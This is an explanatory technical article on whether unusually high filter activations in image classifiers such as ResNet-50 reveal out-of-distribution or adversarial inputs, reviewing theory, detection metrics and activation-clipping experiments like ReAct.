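# Do unusually high filter activations in image classifiers reveal out-of-distribution or adversarial inputs?

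## What a filter response is and what counts as unusually high

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Most classifiers in the research on this subject are convolutional neural networks, which consist of layers of filters. Filters are small pattern detectors whose settings come from training on labelled examples. A filter outputs a number at every position in the image, and the number is larger where the image matches the filter's pattern more closely. Since the patterns come from one particular collection of pictures, researchers have asked whether an abnormally large output could be a sign that the picture is of a kind absent from the training data, that somebody has tampered with it, or that the network is about to mislabel it.

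### From pixels to class scores

ResNet-50, a network of 50 layers, is a convenient example because several of the main experiments use it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained it on ImageNet, a collection with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 64 filters, each with a 7 by 7 grid of weights for each of the three colours, or 147 weights per filter. The network multiplies each pixel value in a patch of the image by the filter's corresponding weight and adds up the products. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the sum, until it has a map of 112 by 112 outputs. This map is the filter's channel. Filters in later layers work the same way but take the previous layer's channels as input instead of the colours. Later stages have smaller maps and more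 channels, and the last stage has 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 positions.

Two further operations follow each weighted sum. One is batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to make training faster. For a raw sum x it computes

y = γ · (x − mean) / √variance + β

where γ and β are numbers that the network learns for each channel. All positions in a channel share the same four numbers. During training, the mean and variance come from the small batch of images in hand. After training they stay fixed at their values for the training data as a whole, and the operation becomes a plain linear transformation. So batch normalization does not pull a strange image back into line: if a picture produces a raw sum ten standard deviations above the channel's training mean, the output is β + 10γ.

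The other operation is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its output, which has no upper limit, is the filter's response, or activation, at that position.

In a ResNet, the layers form blocks, and each block adds its own input to the output of its last convolution before the final ReLU. The input travels along what He and colleagues call a shortcut connection. A response at the end of a block therefore includes both the filter's own output and the input carried by the shortcut, so a high value may have built up over several blocks.

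After the last block comes global average pooling, which averages the 49 positions of each channel into a single number. The resulting 2,048 numbers, h(1) to h(2048), form the penultimate layer, so called because only one layer follows it. (Some papers also speak of a penultimate block, meaning the block before the last, which is a different place in the network.) The final linear layer turns the pooled numbers into one score per class:

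score(c) = w(c, 1) · h(1) + … + w(c, 2048) · h(2048) + b(c)

A large h(k) raises the score of every class that has a positive weight on channel k and lowers the score of every class that has a negative weight on it. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) write the class score, leaving aside the constant b(c), as the length of the vector h times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Large responses can therefore make a network more confident even when the image doesn't match any class better. If all the pooled responses double, the angles, which measure how well the image matches each class, stay the same, but every score doubles and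 the softmax gives the leading class a higher probability.

### Peak, average and norm

"The response of a filter to an image" is ambiguous, because a 7 by 7 channel holds 49 responses. Write a(k, i, j) for the response of filter k at row i and column j. Three summaries are in common use:

- peak response: peak(k) = the maximum of a(k, i, j) over all i and j
- pooled response: h(k) = the sum of a(k, i, j) over all i and j, divided by 49
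- feature norm: ‖h‖ = √(h(1)² + h(2)² + … + h(2048)²)

Peak and pooled response each give one number per filter, whereas the feature norm gives one number for the whole layer. Wan, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior*, compute the first two from the activations just before the pooling step. They point out that pooling discards the distribution of responses within a channel, so a method that starts from the pooled numbers cannot recover it.

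Two made-up maps of 7 by 7 positions illustrate how much this matters. Map A has one response of 9.8 and zeros everywhere else. Map B has a response of 1.5 at every position.

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak response | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| Pooled response | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Length of the map (root of the summed squares) | 9.8 | 10.5 |

A's peak is more than six times as high as B's, but B's average is more than seven times as high as A's. Whether a study finds a filter that responds strongly to one small spot or one that responds moderately across the whole picture to be "unusually high" therefore depends on the statistic it uses. Only the average reaches the final linear layer, so the spike in A has little effect on the class scores unless its weights are very large.

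The term "feature norm" also covers more than one quantity. If A and B were the only two channels in a layer, the vector of pooled responses would be (0.2, 1.5), with a length of about 1.51. Setting A to zero would reduce that only to 1.50. Yu and colleagues use a different norm, FeatureNorm, which is the length of each channel's map averaged over the channels. For A and B it is 10.15, and setting A to zero would reduce it to 5.25. Two papers can both report on "the feature norm" and disagree because isolated spikes affect FeatureNorm much more than they affect the length of the pooled vector.

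### High compared with what

A response of 1.5 can be judged high or low only against a reference, normally the percentiles of the same statistic, in the same layer, over images like those in the training set. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) gives such percentiles for pooled responses in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 on ImageNet: 90% lie below 1.00, 95% below 1.50 and 99% below 2.25. Map B would be at the 95th percentile. Map A, with its average of 0.2, would look ordinary, and a ceiling on pooled responses would not change it. Judging whether its peak of 9.8 is high would require percentiles for peak responses.

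Sun and colleagues set a single limit for all filters. This is simple, but a filter whose activations are usually low can rise far above its normal level and still stay under the limit. The alternative is to set a separate range for each filter from the training data, but with so many filters, at least one will exceed its limit on almost any image. With 2,048 filters and a limit at each filter's 99th percentile, an ordinary in-distribution image exceeds the limit in about 20 filters on average (1% of 2,048). A per-filter test therefore needs either a much stricter limit or a rule about how many filters must exceed it.

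Batch normalization provides another reference for what counts as unusually high. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, observed that a channel's values over the training images roughly follow a bell curve. After normalization, that curve has mean β and standard deviation γ. They call a value typical if it lies within λ standard deviations of β and extreme otherwise, where the user chooses λ. The network already stores β and γ, so nobody has to run the training images through it again. On an exact bell curve with λ = 2, a little over 2% of the training values would be extreme on the high side. The test applies before the ReLU, so its numbers do not translate directly into percentiles of pooled responses.

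### Unknown classes, manipulated images and plain mistakes

A network can handle an input badly in three ways, and a high response might accompany any of them.

An image may belong to a class the classifier was never trained on. A classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles has no output for "none of these", so the softmax divides all of the probability among the ten. Researchers call such an image out-of-distribution (OOD), while in-distribution (ID) images are of the kind the network learned from. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes OOD data as semantically different from the known categories, so the model should not predict a label for it.

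The image may instead be adversarial, meaning that someone has deliberately altered it to make the classifier err, either with changes too faint to notice or with a conspicuous patch. Its true class may still be one the classifier was trained on.

Classifiers also commonly mislabel unaltered images of classes they were trained on. The ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues used has 75.08% accuracy on its ImageNet test images, so it gets about one in four wrong. A useful warning for these errors would have to separate correct labels from incorrect ones among images from the same source, which is a different task from separating photographs of dogs from photographs of house numbers.

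Researchers disagree about which inputs count as out-of-distribution (OOD), as Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) noted in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a standard benchmark for OOD detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count a blurry dog as in-distribution for a network trained to recognize dogs, because the right answer is still "dog". Yu and colleagues also count differences in camera settings or style as OOD. If blur raises a filter's responses, the rise is a false alarm under the first definition and a correct detection under the second.

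Benchmarks further divide OOD images into near-OOD images, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD images, which plainly do not. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues take their near-OOD images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show individual objects. Their far-OOD images are digits, textures and scenes. Resemblance is harder to judge with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so they sort those test sets by how hard they are for existing detectors. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means "hard to detect", and explaining a detector's failure on these images by saying they are near would be circular.

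Many OOD test sets also contain objects from the classes the classifier was trained on. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random pictures from each of the usual test sets for ImageNet. They found an object from an ImageNet class in 59.5% of the pictures from Places, a set of scenes, 25.6% of those from Textures, and 2.5% of a set of plant photographs from iNaturalist. Strong filter responses to pictures in these sets, particularly Places, may therefore be responses to familiar objects. For example, a filter for zebra stripes may respond strongly to a "striped" picture from Textures because there is a zebra in it.

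### Scores and error rates

An OOD detector reduces each image to one number and compares it with a threshold. By convention a higher number means a more familiar image. A common choice is the energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*:

energy score = log( exp(score(1)) + exp(score(2)) + … + exp(score(K)) )

for a network with K classes. (The energy proper is the negative of this, which is why some papers say that OOD images have high energy.) The largest class score dominates the sum. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, while the energy score also depends on how high the scores are overall. Liu and colleagues show this with two images and a CIFAR-10 network. The top softmax probability was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a house number, practically the same, but the energy scores were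 11.19 and 7.11.

An abnormally high response may be a sign of a bad input and also cause such a detector to miss it. If an unfamiliar picture produces unusually high responses in a few channels, and those channels have positive weights for some class, both that class's score and the energy score rise. The detector then treats the picture as familiar.

Two metrics summarize a detector's performance. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Lower is better, and random guessing scores 95%. AUROC is the probability that a random ID image gets a higher score than a random OOD image, so 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still accept many OOD images. With the energy score on ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 86.17% over four OOD test sets, but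 an FPR95 of 58.41%, meaning that the detector accepted more than half of the OOD images.

An AUROC well below 50% is also informative. If a researcher scores images by how low their responses are and gets 30%, reversing the sign of the score gives 70%. Papers also differ on which images they call positive, which can change FPR95 but not AUROC. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, an influential 2017 paper, treats ID images as the positives, as most later work does, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positives. Taken literally, Zhang and colleagues' FPR95 is the share of ID images that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images.

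### A question in two parts

High responses reveal out-of-distribution or adversarial inputs only if such inputs raise the responses and ordinary inputs rarely do. Studies disagree about whether unfamiliar images raise or lower responses. Sun and colleagues report outsized responses to unfamiliar images, while *T2FNorm* (2023) reports generally larger feature norms for familiar ones.

Even if bad inputs reliably produced high responses, a high response would not prove that an input is bad, since good inputs can produce high responses too. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives the example of a perfect picture of a cat that a detector could reject because its feature norm is unusually high. How often this happens matters a great deal when bad inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and that 80% of the unfamiliar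 images but only 5% of the familiar ones exceed some limit. The limit then flags 80 unfamiliar images and 495 familiar ones, so only about 14% of the flagged images are unfamiliar.

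## What theory predicts about responses to unfamiliar images

Theory supports predictions of both stronger and weaker network responses to unfamiliar images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the gaps between a ReLU network's class scores grow without limit as one multiplies almost any input by ever larger numbers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker responses than familiar ones, and that these responses fade further from layer to layer. The two results are compatible because Hein and colleagues increase the size of an image's numbers, whereas Kang and colleagues change what the image looks like.

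### Why responses grow when pixel values grow

In a network without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums, changing only an image's brightness can make the classifier more confident. For example, if a first-layer filter has weights 0.5 and −0.25 on two pixels with values 0.4 and 0.2, its output is 0.15. Doubling both pixel values doubles the output to 0.30. The ReLU preserves this doubling, so the next layer receives doubled inputs, and the same happens in each later layer up to the class scores. If the scores for two classes are 2 and 1, the softmax gives the leading class a probability of 73%. Doubling every pixel value makes the scores 4 and 2 and raises the probability to 88%, and multiplying the original values by ten raises it to 99.995%.

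Real networks have biases, so doubling the pixel values does not exactly double the responses. Hein and colleagues show that the growth wins out in the end:

1. For any one input, each ReLU either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as this on/off pattern stays the same, all the layers collapse into a single formula, score(c) = v(c) · x + q(c), where x is the list of pixel values, v(c) is a list of weights and q(c) is a constant.
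2. Inputs with the same pattern form a region with flat sides. A straight line between two points of a region never leaves it. Since the network has a finite number of ReLUs, there are finitely many regions. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise affine.
3. Now multiply x by a factor α and let α grow, so that the input travels along a straight ray. It cannot return to a region it has left, and the regions are finite in number, so beyond some α it stays in one region for good.
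4. In that last region, score(c) = α · (v(c) · x) + q(c). The constants stay fixed while the gap between the leading class and every other class grows in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of the leading class approaches 100%.

The proof covers convolutional and fully connected layers, shortcut connections, and average and max pooling. It fails if two classes have identical weights v(c) in the last region, which Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine happening in a normally trained network. It also fails for a negligible set of inputs where two classes tie exactly.

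The theorem is about class scores, but the first three steps also hold for every filter. In the last region, a filter's output before its ReLU is α · s + q, where each filter has its own slope s and constant q. As α grows, filters with a positive slope respond ever more strongly and those with a negative slope end up at zero, so even an extreme input does not raise every response. But some responses in the penultimate layer must grow without limit, because the class scores are sums of them with fixed weights.

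Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that networks with layer normalization are an exception. Layer normalization rescales each image's values by their own mean and spread, which keeps the values in later layers bounded however large the input is. Batch normalization does not have this effect because it uses fixed statistics.

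### Real images cannot go far enough

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so if a photograph's brightest pixel is 0.8, multiplying its pixel values by more than 1.25 produces an invalid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images.

They also measured the smallest scaling factor that raised the network's confidence to 99.9% for each of 10,000 random noise images. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). When they projected the scaled images back into the valid range, more than 98% still received over 95% confidence.

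This supports the theorem less than it may seem to, because the projected image is no longer far along any ray. After multiplication by 8.1, about 88% of the pixels in a noise image exceed 1, and the projection sets all of these to 1. The result is a mostly white picture with darker specks, which the network classifies with high confidence.

Without rescaling, the network was less confident on unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network gave its leading class an average probability of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, but 80.0% on house numbers, 76.4% on CIFAR-100 images and 82.5% on smoothed noise. Noise images reached 100% when Hein and colleagues altered them to raise the network's confidence. Some inputs within the valid range therefore produce very high confidence, but the theorem does not explain them, and they do not typically include ordinary photographs of other things.

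Rashid and colleagues tested the same networks on rescaled noise and on valid images, meaning images that a camera could produce. With the top softmax probability as the score, ordinary networks had an FPR95 of at least 99.4% on noise multiplied by 10,000, for all five training sets. The CIFAR-10 network's FPR95 averaged 51.1% across six sets of valid images. The researchers also tested a detector that estimates how common an image's penultimate-layer responses are among the training images. Its FPR95 on the rescaled noise was 0%, as one would expect if the responses were far outside the training range. On valid images, it was 38.0% for CIFAR-10 and 47.7% for MNIST, where the softmax score did much better, at 10.9%. A detector that easily catches extreme responses can therefore still do badly on valid images.

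### Why responses fade on unfamiliar content

Kang and colleagues observed that as inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs drifted towards a constant, which was close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data, or 10% each for ten equally common classes. They found this trend across eight datasets, seven of them image datasets.

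Their explanation is that a layer's trained weight matrix W amplifies some directions much more than others. When W multiplies φ, the vector of responses from the previous layer, the length of the result therefore depends on φ's direction as well as its length. Suppose, for example, that W keeps the first of two coordinates and drops the second. The vectors φ = (4.8, 1.4) for a familiar image and φ = (3, 4) for an unfamiliar one both have length 5, but multiplying by W reduces their lengths to 4.8 and 3. If three layers in a row reduced the signals in this proportion, the unfamiliar image's signal would end up at about a quarter of the familiar one's. The biases, which are the same for every image, would then largely determine the output for the unfamiliar image.

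Kang and colleagues tested this on a four-layer network trained on MNIST, using increasingly rotated digits, and on ResNet20 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) trained on CIFAR-10, using increasingly noisy images. For each layer, they divided the average squared length of Wφ on the altered images by the average on images from the training distribution. In the later layers, this ratio consistently fell as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell more steeply closer to the output.

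They then checked whether the direction of φ was responsible. They took the directions that W amplifies most (its top singular vectors) and computed

overlap = (length of the part of φ along these directions)² / (length of φ)²

In the example above, the overlap is 0.92 for the familiar image and 0.36 for the unfamiliar one. The overlap declined in both networks as the images became stranger. Kang and colleagues also calculated the network's output with all responses in a late layer set to zero, leaving only the biases, and that output was close to the constant guess.

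They found the same trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. In an appendix, they report similar trends in versions of an MNIST and a CIFAR-10 network with batch normalization, with layer normalization and with neither. So batch normalization, which Sun and colleagues blame for abnormally high responses, does not in itself stop a layer's total response from shrinking.

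These measurements do not establish how individual filters respond. Wφ is a layer's output before the bias and the ReLU, and its squared length is a sum over the whole layer, so one filter's output can rise while the total falls. The altered images also show familiar classes, since a rotated 6 is still a 6 and a sketch of a dog still shows a dog. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution, so they would presumably not call these images OOD. The result could plausibly extend to photographs of unknown objects, but these measurements don't show that it does.

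Adversarial images are one exception to the trend. Another comes from a network that Kang and colleagues trained to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces. Blurring the faces made the responses in one of its layers smaller, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture, made them larger. The network also estimated higher ages for noisier faces. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise produced strong responses because it resembled a pattern the network was trained to detect, even though the images as a whole were unlike the training data.

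### What the theorem about fading responses requires

Kang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified network with ReLUs and no biases. The network sorts inputs of length at most 1 into two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and is trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose there is enough training data and the trained network gives every training example an output of at least γ on the correct side of zero. Then, in every layer, the average length of the responses to familiar inputs is at least roughly γ divided by a constant.

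For unfamiliar inputs, the proof relies on earlier findings that this kind of training favours the smallest weights that fit the data. In a network that is deeper and wider than the task requires, these weights form matrices of nearly rank one, meaning that each matrix responds to almost nothing but a single direction. Suppose that in some layer the part of the unfamiliar inputs' responses along that direction has an average length of at most ε. Then the average size of the final output is at most about

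C0 · (ε + C2^(−1/L) · √((L + 1)/L))

where C0 and C2 are constants.

This guarantee is weak. In very deep networks, the second term in the brackets approaches 1 rather than 0, so the bound does not force the output below the level of the training examples, which is at least 1 in this theorem. An intermediate line of the proof has a tighter term that does go to 0. The proof also assumes that training finds the best possible solution, but the earlier findings guarantee only a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.

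The theorem describes what happens if unfamiliar inputs miss the favoured direction, but it doesn't show that they do. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that they usually do, because nobody optimized the network for such inputs. The support for this hypothesis comes from the overlap measurements, so the case for fading responses is mainly empirical.

### Features that barely move and features that are missing

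Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, arrive at a similar picture by following the responses during training. Before training, when the weights are random, a network typically maps all images to nearly the same point in the space of responses. Write F(x) for the vector of responses to image x. During training it moves according to

rate of change of F(x) = − sum over training images m of similarity(x, m) · gradient(m)

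Here gradient(m) is the direction in which the training loss rises fastest as the responses to image m change, and similarity(x, m) measures how much a weight adjustment made for m also affects x. A picture unlike any training image has a low similarity to all of them, so training barely moves its vector. Familiar images spread out while unfamiliar ones stay near the starting point, which Huang and colleagues call the feature space singularity. They show this in a small network trained on MNIST, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images.

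They estimate the location of the singularity by averaging the responses to random noise, and treat images close to it as OOD. Combining the distances from all layers, they reached an AUROC of 99.5% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and 93.1% for photographs of dogs against other ImageNet photographs. The top softmax probability reached 89.9% and 88.5%. However, they tuned their detector with sample images from both sides of each comparison, and someone using a detector would not normally have samples of the images it should reject. The distances for dogs and for other ImageNet photographs were similar in early layers, whereas those for CIFAR-10 and house numbers differed in every layer.

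The singularity need not be at zero. An image close to it produces roughly the same responses as noise, which may be strong for some filters. Still, the theory gives no reason to expect abnormal peaks, since training produces large movements away from the starting point for familiar patterns. Huang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs of bounded length, so it does not cover the endlessly enlarged inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

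*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that detectors based on class scores respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. On this view, unfamiliar objects have smaller feature norms because they strongly activate fewer features. For example, a network trained on dogs and trucks may have filters for fur and wheels but none for a snail's shell, so a snail would produce few strong responses.

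If this is right, a photograph that shows an unknown object next to a known one should pass as familiar, because the known object activates its usual filters. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in more than half of the Places pictures, so those pictures would pass as familiar.

Unknown objects that share many features with the training classes should also pass as familiar. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confuse new classes with very similar familiar ones with high confidence. For instance, a wolf should activate most of the filters in a network trained on dog breeds. Responses should therefore fade mainly for far-OOD images.

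### Size and content

In a network without biases, a single formula accommodates both theories. Each response to an image x equals the length of x times the response to the same image scaled to length 1:

response(x) = ‖x‖ · response(x / ‖x‖)

Hein and colleagues increase an image's length ‖x‖ without changing the scaled image x / ‖x‖, while Kang and colleagues change the scaled image. Kang and colleagues' theorem needs its limit on the length of the inputs because the responses of its networks grow in exact proportion to that length. Multiplying an unfamiliar input by 1,000 would make its weakened responses 1,000 times as large, and they could easily exceed those to any familiar input.

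Changing an image's brightness or contrast changes its length as a vector, and therefore the responses, but the pixel range limits how large these changes can be. So in theory, photographs of clearly unfamiliar things should tend to produce weaker responses overall in the later layers. Responses to corrupted images are harder to predict, because the corruption may happen to resemble a pattern that some filters detect, as the noisy faces seem to have done.

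An image can produce a weaker response overall but an abnormally strong one in a single channel. Suppose a familiar image produces a pooled response of 1.0 in each of 100 channels, which gives a feature norm of 10. An unfamiliar image produces 0.5 in 99 channels and 6.0 in the last. Its feature norm is only about 7.8, even though one channel responds six times as strongly as it did to the familiar image. For images within the pixel range, neither theory predicts such a strong response in one channel or rules it out.

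## Experiments that clip high responses

Theory does not settle whether unfamiliar images produce abnormally strong responses in a few channels. The best-known experiment on the question is ReAct (rectified activations). Sun and colleagues capped the pooled responses in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then computed the class scores from the clipped values. Clipping lowered the energy score's average FPR95 on four sets of unfamiliar images from 58.41% to 31.43%. Later papers often cite ReAct for the claim that unfamiliar images cause abnormally high responses. Other researchers have confirmed that clipping helps on this kind of network, but that is only indirect evidence about the responses themselves.

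### Uneven channels and a ceiling

Sun and colleagues began by averaging the pooled responses of each of the 2,048 channels over ImageNet images, and then over photographs of plants from iNaturalist. The ImageNet averages were nearly the same for all channels. The plant averages varied widely, with some channels far above the rest. They were positively skewed, meaning that their distribution had a longer tail on the high side. The researchers found the same skew with two sets of scene images (SUN and Places) and with Textures, and images of random noise produced a similar pattern.

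ReAct replaces each pooled response h(k) with

min(h(k), c)

so values below the ceiling c stay as they are and higher values become c. With c = 1, for example, responses of 0.3, 0.9 and 6.0 become 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0. If a class has a weight of 0.8 on the third channel, its score falls by 0.8 × 5 = 4. A class with a negative weight on that channel gains instead.

The ceiling is a percentile of the pooled responses to ID images, and it is the same for all channels. Sun and colleagues tried seven percentiles, with noise images standing in for unfamiliar ones, and settled on the 90th. They therefore did not tune the ceiling on the photographs that they later tested. Averaged over the four OOD sets, the different ceilings gave these results:

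| Ceiling c | Percentile | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
| 2.25 | 99th | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
| 1.50 | 95th | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
| 1.00 | 90th | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 0.84 | 85th | 34.08% | 92.05% | 72.91% |
| 0.72 | 80th | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
| 0.50 | 65th | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |
| 0.06 | 10th | 74.70% | 57.55% | 1.22% |

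A ceiling that only 1% of ID responses exceed gave about half of the improvement in FPR95, so the highest responses cause much of the harm to the energy score. Low ceilings also remove useful information. At c = 0.50, the detector was worse than with no ceiling. At c = 0.06, about 90% of the responses to ordinary images became identical, and the network could hardly classify anything. A user can avoid the small loss of accuracy at c = 1.00 by classifying the accepted images from their unclipped responses.

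The benefit varied between test sets. FPR95 fell from 55.72% to 20.38% on the plants, but only from 53.72% to 47.30% on Textures. On MobileNet-v2, a smaller network for mobile devices, the average FPR95 over the four sets fell from 62.39% to 45.02%.

Clipping helped only near the output. A ResNet-50 has four stages of blocks, and clipping after the first, second or third gave an FPR95 of 84.83%, 76.25% and 63.87% respectively, all worse than without clipping. The channel averages for ImageNet and plant photographs also differed less in the early stages. Sun and colleagues attribute this to early layers detecting simple patterns that occur in both familiar and unfamiliar photographs.

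Clipping also helped much less on small images. With a ResNet-18 and six OOD sets, it reduced the average FPR95 from 71.93% to 59.61% for CIFAR-100, but only from 35.60% to 32.91% for CIFAR-10. On one of the six sets, cropped scene images from the LSUN dataset, clipping raised the CIFAR-10 network's FPR95 from 10.19% to 16.99%.

Later comparisons on CIFAR-10 were no more favourable to clipping. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) reports that clipping barely changed the FPR95 of a DenseNet, another convolutional network, from 26.55% to 26.45%. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports that clipping worsened the FPR95 of a ResNet-18 on the OpenOOD benchmark from 48.24% to 51.12%.

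### Why a ceiling could separate the two groups

Sun and colleagues explain the improvement with a statistical model. They treat a response as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ, with negative draws set to zero. The expected trimming, meaning the average amount that a ceiling c removes, is then

σ · φ(t) − (c − μ) · (1 − Φ(t)), with t = (c − μ) / σ

where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t and 1 − Φ(t) is the share of the curve above t.

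With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, a spread of 0.5 gives t = 1, a height of 0.242 and a share above c of 0.159. The expected trimming is then 0.5 × 0.242 − 0.5 × 0.159, or about 0.042. A spread of 1 gives t = 0.5, a height of 0.352 and a share above c of 0.309, so the expected trimming is 0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309, or about 0.198. Doubling the spread makes the expected trimming almost five times as large without moving the centre of the curve.

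For unfamiliar images, the model also includes a skew parameter ε, which is negative when the curve has a longer tail on the high side. With the spread kept at 0.5, changing ε from 0 to −0.4 raises the expected amount clipped from 0.042 to about 0.137. If responses to unfamiliar images are more spread out or more skewed toward high values, clipping therefore lowers them more. Their class scores should fall further than those of familiar images, widening the gap in the energy score.

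The last step requires each class's weights to add up to a positive number. Sun and colleagues argue that adding the same constant to all the weights can always ensure this without changing the class probabilities. But it also raises every class score by the constant times the sum of the pooled responses, which makes the energy score depend more on the total response. They say their main experiments do not need this condition.

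The model assumes that unfamiliar images have greater spread and skew, based on the channel averages, but does not explain why. Sun and colleagues discuss the cause of the skew separately, under batch normalization.

### Batch normalization as a possible cause

Sun and colleagues attribute the abnormally high responses to batch normalization, which applies the means and variances estimated from training images to unfamiliar images, even though those values do not fit them.

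To test this, they recomputed the means and variances from a batch of unfamiliar images. The channel averages for the plants became about as even as those for ImageNet. Averaged over the four OOD sets, the AUROC rose to 97.1%, compared with 93.0% for ReAct and 86.2% for the plain energy score. They call this variant an oracle, because in practice nobody would know in advance that a whole batch of images was unfamiliar. (The table with these results appears to have two headings swapped. It gives ReAct an AUROC of 94.20% on Places and 91.58% on SUN, while the main results have these the other way round. The averages are unaffected.)

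The even averages are weak evidence for the explanation, because the recomputation may produce them for almost any set of images. The recomputation gives each channel, just after normalization, the same mean and standard deviation on the new images as on the training images. The averages should then be even, whatever made them uneven before. Later operations, such as adding the shortcut, could only partly undo this.

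The oracle's high AUROC is also hard to interpret because it comes from comparing familiar images under one set of statistics with unfamiliar images under another. Recomputing the statistics removes much of what the images in a batch have in common. A batch of only ImageNet dogs might lose part of what identifies them as dogs, and might also receive lower scores. Both objections are inferences that could be tested with a batch of closely related familiar images, but Sun and colleagues do not report such a test.

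Sun and colleagues also examined networks with other kinds of normalization. Group normalization computes its statistics from each new image, and weight normalization rescales the filters' weights without using response statistics. Neither relies on stored statistics that might not fit new images, yet channel averages in these networks were also more uneven on unfamiliar images. Clipping lowered the average FPR95 from 66.28% to 51.58% with group normalization and from 50.34% to 26.80% with weight normalization. Batch normalization may add to the unevenness, but it cannot be the only cause. Sun and colleagues suggest more broadly that all of these networks adapt to their training images and therefore respond abnormally to others.

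### Removing a response is different from raising an alarm

ReAct computes an energy score from the clipped responses and uses a high score as a sign that the image is familiar. It never uses a high response as a warning. With c = 1, an image with a pooled response of 6 in some channel gets exactly the same score as an otherwise identical image with a response of 1 there.

Using high responses to flag unusual inputs would require a different detector, such as one that counts the channels above the ceiling or adds up the amounts clipped. Sun and colleagues did not test such a detector. Exceeding their ceiling would be a poor warning sign by itself, since an ordinary ImageNet photograph does so in about 205 channels on average.

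The channel averages are also less informative than they look, because ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, while some of the OOD sets are narrow. The iNaturalist set contains only plants, and the SUN set consists mostly of landscapes, water and gardens. Suppose a channel has a pooled response of 4 when leaves fill the picture and 0.3 otherwise. If leaves fill the picture in 5% of the ImageNet photographs and 80% of the plant photographs, the channel averages 0.49 on ImageNet and 3.26 on the plant set. The plant set then shows a large spike, although no plant photograph produces a stronger response than a leafy photograph from ImageNet.

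By the same reasoning, a set of familiar dog photographs should produce spikes in the channels for fur and snouts. This objection is also an inference, because Sun and colleagues give no averages for a narrow set of familiar images. Gao, He and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support in *TSRE*. They averaged each channel's responses over the training images in each class and found that a channel's class averages are often strongly skewed, as one would expect if a typical channel responds strongly to a few classes and weakly to the rest.

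Guglielmo and Masana avoided the problem by sorting the penultimate-layer responses within each image from lowest to highest, then averaging each rank over images. This average doesn't depend on which channel produces the highest response in each image, so similarity among the images does not by itself make the average look spiky.

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the top-ranked responses were higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones in all five OOD sets, and the low-ranked responses were lower. Sun and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for this network, although their channel averages were not enough to establish it. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the top-ranked responses were lower for unfamiliar images and the low-ranked responses were higher.

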